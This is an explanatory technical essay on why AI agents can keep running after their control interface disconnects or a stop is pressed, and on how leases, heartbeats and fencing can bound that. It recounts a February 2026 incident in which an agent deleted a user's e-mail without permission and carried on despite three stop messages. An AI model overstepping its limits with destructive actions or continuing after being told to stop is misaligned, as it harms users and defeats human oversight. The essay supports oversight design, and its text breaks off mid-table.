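# Stopping an AI agent whose user interface has disconnected

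## What lies between a person pressing Stop and an agent stopping?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an e-mail. The harness also provides a control surface, such as a terminal, web page, desktop window or phone chat, where a person can see what the agent is doing, approve its actions and stop it. In many current systems, the control surface and the part of the harness that does the work are separate programs, often on separate machines, and either can fail while the other keeps running. Pressing Stop in these systems sends a message from the control surface to the program doing the work.

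In a hypothetical case, an agent on a home computer tidies its owner's mailbox. It files newsletters, deletes stale notifications, and should ask before deleting anything a person wrote. The owner started it at the keyboard, went out, and now directs it from a chat on a phone. The owner sees the agent delete a message it should have kept and presses Stop, but the phone loses its connection at about the same moment. This case does not retell the real mailbox incident of February 2026, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* documents a feature, still a research preview, that lets people use a phone or browser to steer a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, running on their own computer.

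### The loop and its parts

A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into work. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run some action. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool call. Everything from the user's message to that last reply is one turn, which Bolin notes could include hundreds of tool calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses "step" for one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it.

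When an agent is clearing out a mailbox, the model receives a list of subject lines and replies with a call to delete some of them. The harness deletes them and reports back, and the model requests the next batch. This loop needs no input between batches, so it continues in the owner's absence unless a programmer has added a step that requires a person, such as an approval gate, where the harness should wait for a yes or no.

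The message from the phone goes first to a host process, which starts and stops runs and relays messages, approval requests and answers. The executor, the part of the harness that runs the loop and its tools, sits behind the host. It sends requests to a model provider, the service that computes the replies, usually in a distant data centre. It also starts most tools as child processes, which are separate programs that the operating system tracks individually and that can outlive the program that started them. The tool then contacts an outside service, here the mail company's servers, which carry out the deletion.

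Builders can combine these parts or keep them separate. Joshi notes that a command-line harness may run the host and executor in one process. Chen (2026) reports in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that Codex's terminal interface originally ran in the same process as the loop, while the web version runs the interface in a browser tab and the loop in a container, an isolated environment on a server. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* likewise distinguishes sessions on the user's machine from sessions in the cloud.

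### One press of Stop, hop by hop

A stop can go wrong before any signal leaves the phone. In a chat, the owner may well type "stop" instead of pressing a button, and the two can take different routes. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the reference for the program that hosts Codex runs, lists one command that adds the user's text to the current turn and another that requests that the turn be cancelled. Added text goes to the model, which may or may not act on it, while a cancellation goes to the harness. Some harnesses instead hold a message sent during a turn until the next turn, an option that Joshi describes as simple but late. A typed "stop" would then arrive only after the agent had finished tidying the mailbox.

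The press must then cross the network. If the phone has no signal, it may drop the press or deliver it when the signal returns, by which time the agent may be doing something else. Even with a working connection, the server may reject the request. The Codex server has an experimental mode in which it accepts connections over a network, and when its queue is full in that mode, it rejects new requests with a retry-later error. If a harness queues Stop like any other request, a full queue can cause the same kind of rejection. The alternative on Joshi's list is a stop request that goes ahead of the queue and identifies its sender.

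The host has to match the press to a run. Codex's cancellation command carries the identifiers of both the conversation and the turn, which helps prevent a late stop from cancelling the wrong work. However, a phone that has missed the latest events may send the identifier of a turn that has already ended. If the host has crashed, nothing receives the press, even if the executor survived.

An executor checks for a stop only at points its programmers chose. Joshi contrasts checking once per step, which adds little overhead but can let one more tool start, with checking before every tool start and every new model request. In one corner case he lists, a stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, and the harness treats the stop as another failure.

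If the executor is waiting for the model when the stop arrives, it can drop the connection and discard the reply. Joshi tried this once, in mid-reply, and the run ended immediately. During the wait, the owner can't tell from the screen whether the model is thinking or the provider is dead, and a silent screen is poor evidence that anything has stopped. When Joshi set up a fake provider that never answered, his harness, a desktop program called Crewroom, showed nothing for the first 300 seconds, and the run had still not ended at 1,000 seconds, the limit he had set for the trial.

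Another problem is that a tool already running can continue after the agent's loop stops. Joshi had Crewroom start a 30-second command and, four seconds in, pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program in a terminal. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", and the loop did stop, since no new request went to the model. But in all three runs, the command ran to its end and finished its side effect. Joshi was testing his own unpublished program in a non-interactive mode, with scripted replies in place of a real model, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often it happens elsewhere.

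The tool sends its request to the mail service. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts an action as executed at its commit point, after which the tool cannot revoke it by itself. Examples are handing off an e-mail for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment. Ending every process on the home computer will not undo the effect of an action that has passed this point. The mail company may offer to restore a deleted message, but someone has to know to take that second action. After the tool has sent its request and before the service has answered, the executor has no record of whether the deletion happened. An effect that arrives after the control surface has reported the run as cancelled is an orphaned action.

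Last, confirmation of the stop has to reach the phone. Codex's server answers a successful cancellation request with an empty result, and the turn then finishes with the status "interrupted". Neither message describes the state of the mail server. If the phone is offline when the server sends them, the owner won't know whether the agent stopped.

### Closing, disconnecting, pausing, cancelling, killing

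People use "stop" for several events that have quite different results, and from a phone they can be hard to tell apart.

Closing a window removes an interface for controlling the agent, but whether it also stops the agent depends on where the agent's loop runs. The Codex server has a command that lets a client unsubscribe from a conversation. OpenAI specifies that after the last client leaves, the server keeps the conversation loaded until there have been no subscribers and no activity for 30 minutes. An agent that is still working produces activity, so losing its last viewer should not by itself interrupt the work.

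A connection can drop without anyone intending it and without a closing message. The phone then receives nothing from the computer, and the computer may be unable to tell a disconnected phone from an owner who isn't sending anything. Chen treats this as normal for the web version of Codex, where the server holds the state so that work continues when a tab closes or the network drops.

A pause suspends work that somebody expects to resume. In Codex, an approval request pauses the turn until the client answers "allow" or "deny". If the only client is a phone without a signal, the turn waits. Khan writes that people usually expect a pause to guarantee that no action in the run that requires approval takes effect between the pause and the decision. He describes this as a contract that the names and documentation of such controls imply. Vendors do not promise it as a formal specification.

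Cancelling ends the current turn and normally leaves the conversation open for another message. Under Khan's corresponding clause, the run has no further effects once the caller has observed the stop. Ending the loop is not enough to meet this clause, because it covers work the loop has already handed to a tool. OpenAI also lists separate commands for these jobs. One interrupts a turn, an experimental one stops all of a conversation's background terminals, and others terminate individual commands or processes.

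Killing a process means that the operating system ends it, whether or not the program cooperates. It is a kind of hard stop, which the harness, the operating system or the network enforces without any help from the model. Force-quitting the chat app on the phone kills the wrong process, because it removes only the control surface. In Joshi's trials, killing the executor worked better than pressing Ctrl-C. When he killed Crewroom four seconds into the 30-second command, the command died with it all three times, whereas it had kept running after Ctrl-C. This result may not hold elsewhere, because he reports that in other harnesses a tool's process survived a crash and completed later. Killing the executor also destroys whatever it had in memory. On resuming, Crewroom recorded the outcome of the interrupted command as unknown, which is about as much as any program could accurately record, and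 instructed the model to check before repeating the command.

### Split-brain execution

Split-brain execution occurs when the control surface and the executor have different records of whether the agent is running, stopped or waiting. The term comes from computer clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one. If two machines in a cluster lose contact, each may treat the other as failed and take control, and both then write to the same data. Remedies include leases, which are permissions that expire unless renewed, and fencing, which blocks requests from a machine that has lost its role.

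The borrowed term fits in one respect, because two parts of the system hold contradictory states and the messages that would reconcile them are not getting through. The phone shows the agent as stopped while the agent is still deleting mail on the computer.

In other respects the comparison is misleading. The owner has lost knowledge of a single worker and authority over it, but is not a second executor. A phone that shows the wrong status deletes no mail, and a vote between the two sides could not settle whether the agent is running, because only the agent's side has the facts. The cluster sense applies fully if the owner sees "stopped" and starts a second agent on the same mailbox while the first is still working. Joshi lists a similar corner case, in which two executors write to one conversation log, and Crewroom prevents the second from starting.

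Even the executor's own records can be wrong. In the Ctrl-C trials, the harness recorded the command as aborted when it had not been, so a screen that displayed the record accurately would still have been wrong. The combinations below therefore compare what the screen shows with what the agent and its tools are actually doing.

| The screen shows | In fact the agent is | The owner's position |
|---|---|---|
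| Running | Running | Correctly informed, but able to stop the agent only if the connection works |
| Stopped | Stopped | Correctly informed, and safe unless something restarts the work |
| Stopped | Running | Falsely reassured while the deletions continue |
| Running | Stopped | Waiting for work that nobody is doing |

The dangerous mismatch is a screen that shows "stopped" while the agent is still running, because it leaves the owner with no reason to keep trying. An owner who knew the stop had failed could phone a neighbour, go home, or change the mailbox password. Joshi produced this mismatch at a working terminal, so it can happen without a lost connection.

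A screen that shows "running" after the agent has stopped mostly wastes time. It does harm when someone depends on the work, or when the agent stopped halfway and the owner assumes it is still working.

A correct status on the screen can be dangerous too. A phone that has lost contact may keep showing the last status it received. If that status was "running" and the agent is still running, the display is correct only by luck, and the Stop button does nothing. A "stopped" status can also be true only for a while. Joshi describes a crash marker that survives a deliberate stop, so that a later restart resumes the work the person had ended, though he says he believes this and has not tested it.

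An agent waiting for approval is hard to place in the table because it is neither working nor finished. Joshi's corner cases include a display that reads "nothing running" while a conversation waits for approval. In a worse case, a person stops a run but the old approval request stays on the screen, and a late press of Allow makes the harness run the step. In the mailbox example, the agent had already asked to delete a letter from a friend when the owner pressed Stop. If the harness has not withdrawn the request, an accidental tap on the phone that evening could still delete the letter.

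## How does an agent come to keep running without its interface?

An agent that keeps running after its interface disconnects may be working as intended, because some developers design the server side to continue without the page. In other cases, a typed stop command is still waiting in a queue, the Stop button is missing or frozen, or the work has moved to a program the interface doesn't control. The interface may also show that the work has stopped when the stop command never reached it. These causes can overlap, which makes an incident hard to diagnose from the outside.

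### Servers built to outlive the page

A model's answer to a long task reaches the browser as a stream, with the server sending text as the model produces it. People refresh pages, close tabs and lose signal during long tasks, and a server that abandoned the task each time would waste a lot of work. *Chatbot Resume Streams*, from the documentation for Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building chat applications, describes how to avoid this. The server gives each stream an identifier, stores the stream's pieces in a database and saves the identifier with the conversation. When the browser reconnects, it checks whether the conversation has an active stream. If so, the server replays the stored pieces and continues the stream from there. This requires the server to keep working while the browser is disconnected.

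The drawback is that the server can no longer treat a closed connection as an instruction to stop. An abort now only closes the browser's connection, while a cancellation tells the server to end the work. In Vercel's toolkit, the browser function stop() performs an abort. With resumption switched on, calling it has the same effect on the server as closing the tab or refreshing the page, and none of the three should end the generation. If a developer connects a Stop button only to stop(), the button ends the display, but Vercel warns that the model request or background job can continue and that the browser may reconnect to the same stream. The owner of the mailbox would see the text stop while the deletions continued, and might find the agent still producing text after reloading the page.

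Vercel's remedy is a separate stop endpoint, an address on the server that the button calls. The server looks up the active stream, saves the partial reply, cancels the work that feeds the stream, and clears the identifier if it still belongs to that stream. Developers have to write the cancellation code themselves, since it depends on whether the work is a model request, a queued job or a workflow. Vercel also tells them not to call the endpoint when a page closes, because that counts as a disconnect. The documentation for version 5 of the toolkit didn't offer this remedy, and told developers to choose between being able to resume streams and being able to abort them.

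Even with resumption switched off, the model can keep running after the user presses the stop button. Vercel's *Stopping Streams* explains that stop() then closes the request, but the model stops only if the server software reports the closed connection and the developer's code forwards that signal to the model call.

A user of VoltAgent, another framework for building agents, filed a bug report describing a break of this kind. The user turned on resumable streams, started a long generation and aborted it from the client, but the model on the server kept generating to the end. The user attributes this to a request handler that discards the abort signal, and proposes a cancel endpoint like the one VoltAgent already has for workflows. This is one user's account of one version, with no failure rate, and the maintainers may have fixed the problem since.

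Cloudflare runs agents on its own network. Its *Agents SDK v0.12.4* (2026), the notes for a May release, announces that a server turn now keeps running when the browser's stream breaks, while stop() still cancels it. Developers who want closing the page to cancel the work must set an option that is off by default. Cloudflare's chat component is a wrapper around Vercel's, but in Vercel's product stop() may only close the connection. When a person presses Stop in Cloudflare's version, the button sends a cancel message, the server turns it into a signal, and the developer's code must pass that signal to the model call. Otherwise the call keeps running in the background.

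The same separation exists on people's own computers. According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate supervisor process runs Claude Code's background sessions, which keep working after the terminal is closed. They resume after the computer sleeps but stop if it shuts down. The usual ways to exit a terminal program, such as pressing Ctrl+C twice or typing /exit, only detach the user from the session. To end the session from inside it, the user has to type /stop. A session that repeats a task on a schedule will start its next round even with nobody attached.

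Some vendors require an open interface for part of the agent's work. Replit, whose agent builds software inside an online editor, processes queued messages automatically only while an editor session is connected on desktop or mobile. Closing every editor should keep the agent from starting the next queued message, but the rule doesn't cover the turn already in progress.

### A typed stop that waits its turn

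When a person types "stop" in a chat, how the message is handled depends on a queue setting that they may never have seen. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines and direct through chat apps. Its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists four such settings, and Cloudflare's chat component has five.

| Product and setting | What happens to an ordinary message sent while the agent works |
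|---|---|
| OpenClaw, steer (default) | The model normally receives it after the current batch of tool calls |
| OpenClaw, followup | It waits for the run to end, then gets a turn of its own |
| OpenClaw, collect | It waits for the run to end, then joins other waiting messages in one turn |
| OpenClaw, interrupt | OpenClaw ends the run and starts a new one with the newest message |
| Cloudflare, queue (default) | It waits for the current turn and any earlier messages |
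| Cloudflare, latest | It waits, and loses its turn if a newer message arrives |
| Cloudflare, merge | It waits, then joins other waiting messages in one turn |
| Cloudflare, debounce | It waits for a quiet spell, 750 milliseconds by default, and only the newest message gets a turn |
| Cloudflare, drop | The server ignores it and does not save it |

Only OpenClaw's interrupt setting ends work that is already running. By default, Cloudflare delivers a typed stop late, as Joshi describes, and the drop setting discards it. OpenClaw's steer setting is quicker, but OpenClaw's *Steering queue* specifies that steering does not interrupt a tool call already running. If the model has requested a single command that deletes 500 messages, the typed stop reaches the model only after all 500 are deleted. OpenClaw adds that when steering is unavailable, the message waits until the whole run ends.

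Some harnesses treat certain chat messages as a cancellation. OpenClaw currently lists 20 English phrases, among them "stop", "abort", "halt" and "please stop", and equivalents in several other languages also work. The phrase has to be the entire message, so "Stop, those are my tax records" would presumably go to the model as ordinary text. The strictness is sensible, since otherwise a request to stop the newsletters would also halt the agent, but a person in a hurry is quite likely to add a few words.

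In a Claude Code background session, a reply that is exactly /stop ends the session at once, whether it is working or waiting, while most other replies join the queue. The list of background sessions can also include plain shell commands running as background jobs. These commands receive /stop as typed input, so its effect depends on the command.

### The OpenClaw mailbox, February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her e-mail and that she could not stop it from her phone. PC Gamer (2026) identifies her as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, a role that partly explains why the story spread. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes the accompanying screenshot.

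By her account, she had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The same workflow had gone well on a small "toy" inbox, for weeks according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On her real inbox, the agent started running bulk-delete commands. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's keep list. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

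The screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, and she ran to her Mac mini, the desktop computer running the agent, to stop it.

The user's phone appears, from the screenshot, to have still been connected. The agent's commands were appearing in the chat around her messages, so she could see roughly what it was doing, but she could not control it from there. The case therefore supports the claim that an interface can keep showing an agent's activity even when it cannot stop the agent.

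Two things went wrong, and they need separate explanations. The agent began deleting without permission, and it did not stop when she objected.

Yue's explanation for the first is compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation, typically by having a model summarise it, so that it fits within the model's text limit. She wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her original instruction was lost as a result. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, presents this as her belief, which seems right. Her explanation fits the fact that the small inbox caused no trouble. However, a model can also disregard an instruction it still has, and neither her posts nor the screenshot shows what text the model had received when it issued the delete commands. Her instruction was only text given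 to the model. An approval gate in the harness, if it covered those commands, would have held them back whether or not the model followed her instruction.

Compaction is a poor explanation of the second failure, since her stop messages were new and she sent three of them in a row. A change to OpenClaw suggests a better explanation, which is that the harness may not have recognized her messages as stop commands. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), test version 2026.2.24-beta.1 adds "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger an abort, and it accepts trailing punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" The current list also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her messages would now count as stop commands.

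The part of the notes that describes the change does not name Yue, but the version number contains the date of the day after her post, and the wording matches her screenshot so closely that the maintainers were very probably responding to it. If so, the harness treated at least two of her three messages as ordinary text on the evening she sent them. A bare "stop" might have worked, because the notes describe the change as expanding an existing set of phrases.

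If OpenClaw treated the stop messages as ordinary text, the queue setting would have determined when the model received them. Under followup or collect, they would have waited until the run ended, which is consistent with the new commands that kept appearing in the chat. Under steer, the model should have received them between commands and would then have had to continue despite them. We would need her version number and queue setting to tell which happened, and OpenClaw's current description of the settings may not match the February software. Her account and the screenshot together are good evidence that the stop messages failed, but the reason is inferred from a later fix.

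### Controls that are missing, frozen or blocked

Yue could at least type a message to the agent. The minimal chat page in Cloudflare's *Chat agents* has a text box and a Send button but no Stop button, and its code disables Send while a reply is streaming. The page is a starting example, and developers can easily add a Stop button. If someone put the page online unchanged, users couldn't send even the word "stop" until the reply had finished.

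A fault can also lock the controls. Cloudflare's May release notes list a fixed bug in which the chat component could stay in its streaming state if the original connection dropped before the final response of a recovered turn. On a page that disables its Send button during streaming, the button would probably have stayed disabled after the work was over, leaving the user unable to send a message to an agent that only appeared busy.

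In Claude Code, opening a frozen session can restart it. A background session that was in the middle of a response when the computer went to sleep may be unresponsive when the computer wakes. When someone opens the session, the supervisor restarts its process and the session continues the interrupted response, even if the person only wanted to check whether the agent was still running. This is convenient if the agent was fixing a bug, but much less so if it was clearing out a mailbox.

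The stop control can also fail if the program that should carry out the stop has hung. In Claude Code's list of sessions, Ctrl+X stops the selected session, and a second press within two seconds deletes it. Anthropic states that the second press works even when the stop attempt fails, for instance because the background service is not responding, and that the deletion then ends the session's process itself. Because the command is labelled as deletion, a person who wants to keep the session as evidence of what happened might hesitate to use it, although the conversation transcript remains on the machine.

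An approval dialog may fail to appear because the window has to draw it. In Cloudflare's component, the server holds an action that requires approval, and the developer's page checks for the pending request and shows the Approve and Reject buttons. The example in *Chat agents* checks for a state named "approval-required", but another passage of Cloudflare's documentation uses the name "approval-requested". A page that checks for a name the server doesn't use would show no buttons, and the turn would keep waiting because nobody could approve or reject the action.

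When a background session in Claude Code is waiting on a permission prompt, a person can select the session in the list and type "no" in the reply panel, but this does not answer the prompt. The reply goes into the message queue, and the person has to open the full session to respond. This fault is safer than a Stop button that doesn't work, because the action does not run while the prompt is unanswered.

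### Work that has moved to another executor

A person can start a job in one program and hand it to another, sometimes with a single key. In Claude Code, pressing the left arrow on an empty prompt moves the conversation from the terminal to the background. If a tool is running, Claude Code usually waits about ten seconds and then moves the conversation anyway. It stops any shell command still running in the foreground, and the agent has no record in its new session that the command started, so it may run the command again. Repeating a command that only reads files wastes a little time, but repeating one that had already sent half of a batch of e-mails could send those e-mails twice.

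If a user submits a message during the move and it is still waiting on hooks, Claude Code doesn't send it. Hooks are scripts that a user can set to run at fixed points, such as before a prompt goes to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, "nothing on screen says so". The text stays in the prompt history, but a person who had typed "stop" would have little reason to look there.

The /fork command copies the conversation into a new background session while the original keeps running. The copy inherits any permissions the person granted with "don't ask again", but it then runs independently, so stopping the original should not stop the copy. Someone who forked a mailbox session to try a different filing scheme would have two agents to stop, and the one they can see might not be the one causing harm.

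With a cloud executor, the vendor can also stop and restart the program for reasons unrelated to the user. On Cloudflare, each agent runs in a Durable Object, a small program with its own storage that the company may shut down because of a code update, inactivity or a resource limit. The shutdown permanently ends the connection to the model. If chat recovery is on, the agent automatically picks up the interrupted turn when the program next starts, and by default it continues from the partial answer. Recovery is off by default in the ordinary chat component and on in Think, Cloudflare's ready-made harness.

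A turn that recovers after such a shutdown may lose the signal used to cancel it. A program that starts a turn, such as a parent agent giving a child agent a job, can keep this signal to cancel the turn later. Cloudflare notes that the signal exists only in memory, so when the child resumes, the parent's old signal no longer reaches it. A person's Stop button instead sends a message from the page, so this gap mainly affects agents that other software supervises.

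By default, Cloudflare's framework stops trying to recover a turn after five minutes without progress, but any progress restarts the clock, and there is no cap on the total amount of work. A turn that keeps making progress can therefore resume after any number of interruptions. Developers can set a cap or add a check that refuses further recovery once a turn has spent too much money. They can also discard stale turns, and one example in the documentation does not continue any turn that began more than two minutes earlier. Without such a rule, an agent could resume a job that its owner assumed had ended.

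### A screen that reports the stop too early

In Joshi's Ctrl-C trials, the harness recorded a command as aborted, but the command ran to completion. Browser code alone can produce the same false report. In the longer of Vercel's two examples, the Stop button sends a request to the stop endpoint and closes the local stream without waiting for a response. If the user's phone has no signal, the request fails and the text on the screen stops, but the server keeps working.

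The shorter example, in Vercel's *Abort and resumable streams*, waits for the server's reply before closing the local stream, so the agent would not falsely appear to have stopped if the network were down. But neither example checks whether the reply is an error. If the server returned an HTTP error code because it could not cancel the work, the screen would look the same as if the work had been cancelled.

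Even a reply of "success" may not mean that the agent has stopped. The endpoint in Vercel's sample code returns "success" after it cancels a stream, but also when it finds no active stream on record or when the request names a stream that a newer one has replaced. The last case is deliberate, like the turn identifier in Codex's cancellation command. But the user gets the same reply in all three cases, including the one in which an agent is still running.

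The order of operations in the sample leaves another gap. When a new message arrives, the server clears the old stream identifier, calls the model, and records the new identifier only once the stream exists. If a stop request arrives in between, the server finds no active stream, cancels nothing, and still reports success. The gap is probably short, but it comes just after the person has sent an instruction, when people tend to notice that they have sent the wrong one. These are teaching examples, and it is unknown how many products use them unchanged.

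Background processes that an agent started can also keep running after the screen correctly shows that its loop has stopped. OpenClaw's stop phrases abort the current task, but according to its documentation, killing background processes started by the agent's command tool takes a separate command. The user has to ask the agent to run this command with the identifier of the process to kill. A person who has just stopped an agent for misbehaving therefore depends on the same agent to kill the processes it left running. This is not a hard stop, and a user chatting from a phone may have no way to make one.

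A chat page can look idle when its agent is about to resume. While Cloudflare's server restores an interrupted turn, it broadcasts a "recovering" status so that the page doesn't seem frozen. The ordinary chat component, unlike Think, doesn't resend that status to a page that connects partway through. An owner who opens the chat at that point could think the agent has stopped and close the page before the agent resumes.

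## How can an agent detect that nobody can reach it?

An executor can't check directly whether a Stop would reach it. It can only measure how long it has gone without a message from the control surface and apply a rule about how much silence to accept. In the mailbox example, the computer at home is deleting messages and has received nothing from the phone for ten seconds. The computer can't tell whether the phone has a flat battery or is on a slow connection with its next message already on the way.

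### Why silence is ambiguous

Groups of machines that have to agree on something, such as which of them is in charge, face the same problem. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, study networks with no upper limit on how long a message can take, so a message may still arrive however long a machine has waited for it. A well-known result is that if even one machine in such a network might crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others reach agreement, because they can't tell a crashed machine from one that is only "very slow".

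Chandra and Toueg got around this by allowing the detector to make mistakes and defining which mistakes a system can tolerate. Their failure detector keeps a list of processes that may have crashed. Completeness means that every crashed process eventually ends up on the list, and accuracy limits how often working processes do. A detector could easily achieve completeness alone by listing every process, or accuracy alone by listing none. In the implementation they sketch, each process regularly sends an "is-alive" message. If none arrives within a timeout, the detector lists the sender. If a message arrives later, the detector removes the sender from the list and lengthens the timeout.

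Lengthening the timeout after every false alarm works if message delays have some limit, even an unknown one, because the timeout eventually exceeds it. But it is a poor rule for an agent, because the harness could end up letting the agent work for minutes with nobody able to stop it.

The right timeout also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, a toolkit that removed wrongly suspected processes from its groups, in effect forcing them to crash. Isis therefore needed timeouts close to the worst-case delay, and at the time it used more than ten seconds. Algorithms that lose only time when the detector is wrong can use timeouts closer to the average delay. By the same logic, a harness that kills the run when the timeout expires should wait longer than one that can resume it.

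A crash detector is wrong if it lists a phone as crashed when the phone has only lost its signal in a tunnel. An alarm that means "nobody can reach this agent" would be correct in the same case, because the phone's owner can't stop the agent from the tunnel. This kind of alarm is false only if a Stop would have got through.

### Heartbeats and leases

A heartbeat is a message that a program repeats at regular intervals to show that it still works. Heartbeats from the computer to the phone let the phone show that the agent is alive, but they don't inform the computer whether the phone is receiving anything. To detect that it is on its own, the executor needs heartbeats from the phone, preferably along the route a Stop would take. (Some workflow systems, such as Temporal, also use the replies to a running task's heartbeats to deliver a cancellation.)

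Unlike a heartbeat alone, a lease determines what the agent may do during a silence, because the lease expires unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for file servers. A workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease on it, lasting perhaps ten seconds. Until the lease ends, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can reuse its copy without checking. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. Leases suit a broken connection well because they expire without any message having to get through.

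For an agent, the control surface (here, the phone) grants the executor a lease and sends a renewal every few seconds. The executor sets the lease to expire a fixed time after each renewal arrives. It checks the lease before starting any action, including a retry, and starts nothing if the lease has expired.

The phone also has to stop sending renewals as soon as its owner presses Stop. The network could lose the stop request, or a full queue could reject it, and further renewals would then keep the agent running. Without them, the agent still stops when the lease runs out.

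Gray and Cheriton also give a reason to keep leases short but above zero. With a zero-length lease, the workstation would have to check with the server before every read, much as an agent would have to contact the phone before every action. In their model of one file system, a ten-second lease cut the traffic from these checks to a tenth, and longer leases saved little more. The exact figure won't carry over to agents, because they start actions at different rates and use slower links. But a lease of a few seconds probably avoids most of the messages for agents too.

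### How long the agent can go on

The lease limits how long an unreachable agent can keep acting. Let L be the length of the lease, d the longest a renewal can take to get from the phone to the computer, and C the longest an uninterruptible tool call can run. The count starts when the phone sends the last renewal that gets through.

That renewal arrives no later than d. The executor then sets its lease to expire L later, so the lease ends by d + L, and no new action starts after that. An action that starts at the last moment can run for up to C, so it takes effect by d + L + C.

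With a 15-second lease, a maximum delay of 1 second and tool calls of up to 30 seconds, the last new action starts within 16 seconds and the last effect occurs within 46 seconds. An agent that starts an action every 2 seconds would start about eight in those 16 seconds. If it had no lease, it would start 1,800 during an hour without a signal.

The limit is on time, so the damage still depends on what the actions do. The owner loses eight messages if each of the eight actions deletes one, but 4,000 if each is a bulk command that deletes 500.

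Cutting the lease from 15 seconds to 5 takes 10 seconds off both limits, the latest time a tool call can start and the latest time it can have an effect. Cutting the longest tool call from 30 seconds to 10 takes 20 seconds off the second limit but doesn't change the first.

The bound holds only under fairly strong assumptions. The executor must check the lease before starting each command, with almost no delay between the check and the start. If it checks only once per step, and the model has requested six commands in that step, the later commands can start after the lease has expired.

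Each tool's effect must end with its call. A command that launches a background process can return in a second and leave the process deleting files all night, and a command that schedules an e-mail for the next morning has an effect long after C has passed. The harness must also enforce C as a time limit, because d + L + C is undefined for a command without one.

If the phone were on a mobile network, I would worry most about the assumed maximum delay d, except that the executor can remove that assumption. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) cites an incident at GitHub in which the network held packets for about 90 seconds. If the phone sent a renewal just before its owner pressed Stop, and the network delivered it 90 seconds late, the executor would grant itself a fresh 15-second lease and could start new actions up to 105 seconds after the phone sent the renewal.

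The executor can fix this by sending the phone a numbered request for each renewal and, when the reply arrives, counting the lease from the moment it sent the request. A reply that arrives 90 seconds late then renews a lease that has already ended. Since the phone can reply only after the executor has sent a request, the last new action starts within L of the phone's last reply, and neither limit depends on d any longer. In practice, this shortens each lease by the round-trip time.

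These limits also need a correction for clock error. If the executor's clock runs slow by a fraction r, a lease of L by that clock lasts up to L / (1 − r) in real time. The last start then comes within d + L / (1 − r), and the last effect within d + (L + C) / (1 − r) if the harness times its tool calls by the same clock. A clock running 1% slow, which is a large error for a computer clock, would raise the limits only from 16 and 46 seconds to about 16.2 and 46.5.

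Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock on the side that holds the lease is dangerous because it extends the permission, whereas a fast one only ends it early. They also note that the two clocks don't have to show the same time if the message gives the lease as a duration, such as "15 seconds", and the drift has a known limit. If the message gave an end time instead, such as "18:03:15", any disagreement between the two clocks would add to the exposure.

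Sudden clock jumps are worse than drift. Kleppmann warns that a computer's time of day can jump, for example when the machine syncs with a time server, and a backward jump lengthens every lease measured by it. Programmers usually avoid this with a monotonic clock, which only counts forward. But on Linux the standard monotonic clock stops while the machine sleeps. If a laptop went to sleep with ten seconds left on its lease, it could wake the next morning with ten seconds left, and the agent could resume deleting mail. A lease on Linux should instead use the clock that includes time asleep.

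### Fencing off a late request

A program can check its lease, find it valid, and then freeze before it acts. Kleppmann describes this happening when a program pauses to free unused memory, which has occasionally taken minutes. Checking again just before acting doesn't solve the problem, since the program can freeze after the second check too. The request can also be sent on time and then be delayed in the network.

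Fencing deals with this by having the system that receives a request reject it if it is out of date. In Kleppmann's example, a lock service issues each lease with a number that increases each time. Client 1 gets number 33 and freezes, and its lease expires. Client 2 gets number 34 and writes to the storage server, which records the number. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with number 33, the server rejects it because it has already accepted a higher number. etcd, a database for coordinating machines, includes two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease problem and this solution.

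The technique is old and requires little code. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's programmers used it when several copies of a program needed to elect one to write to a file server. The elected copy sent the number with each write, and the programmers added one test to the file server to reject any write with a number lower than the current one.

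An agent's harness could number its runs in the same way, but a stop, unlike a handover, doesn't create a new number. In Kleppmann's example, the server refuses 33 only because it has already received 34. If the mailbox owner stops run 33 and doesn't start another, the server would still accept a late deletion from run 33. The stop itself therefore has to raise the lowest number that the server accepts. Burrows describes a version that would also work, in which the server checks the request against the lock service's current record instead of the last number it received.

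Fencing has two limits. Ordinary mail services don't check run numbers, so someone would have to put a gate in front of them that does. A phone without a signal can't raise the run number. Until it reconnects or somebody else raises the number, only the lease limits the agent.

### How often a working link looks dead

A short lease stops an unreachable agent sooner, but it also interrupts more agents whose owners could have stopped them. Suppose the phone sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds, or 17,280 a day, and the network loses each one independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that three given heartbeats in a row all go missing is 0.01³, or one in a million, so an executor that raises the alarm after three misses in a row would raise a false alarm about once every 58 days.

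| Misses in a row before the alarm | Silence since the last heartbeat | False alarms with 1% independent loss |
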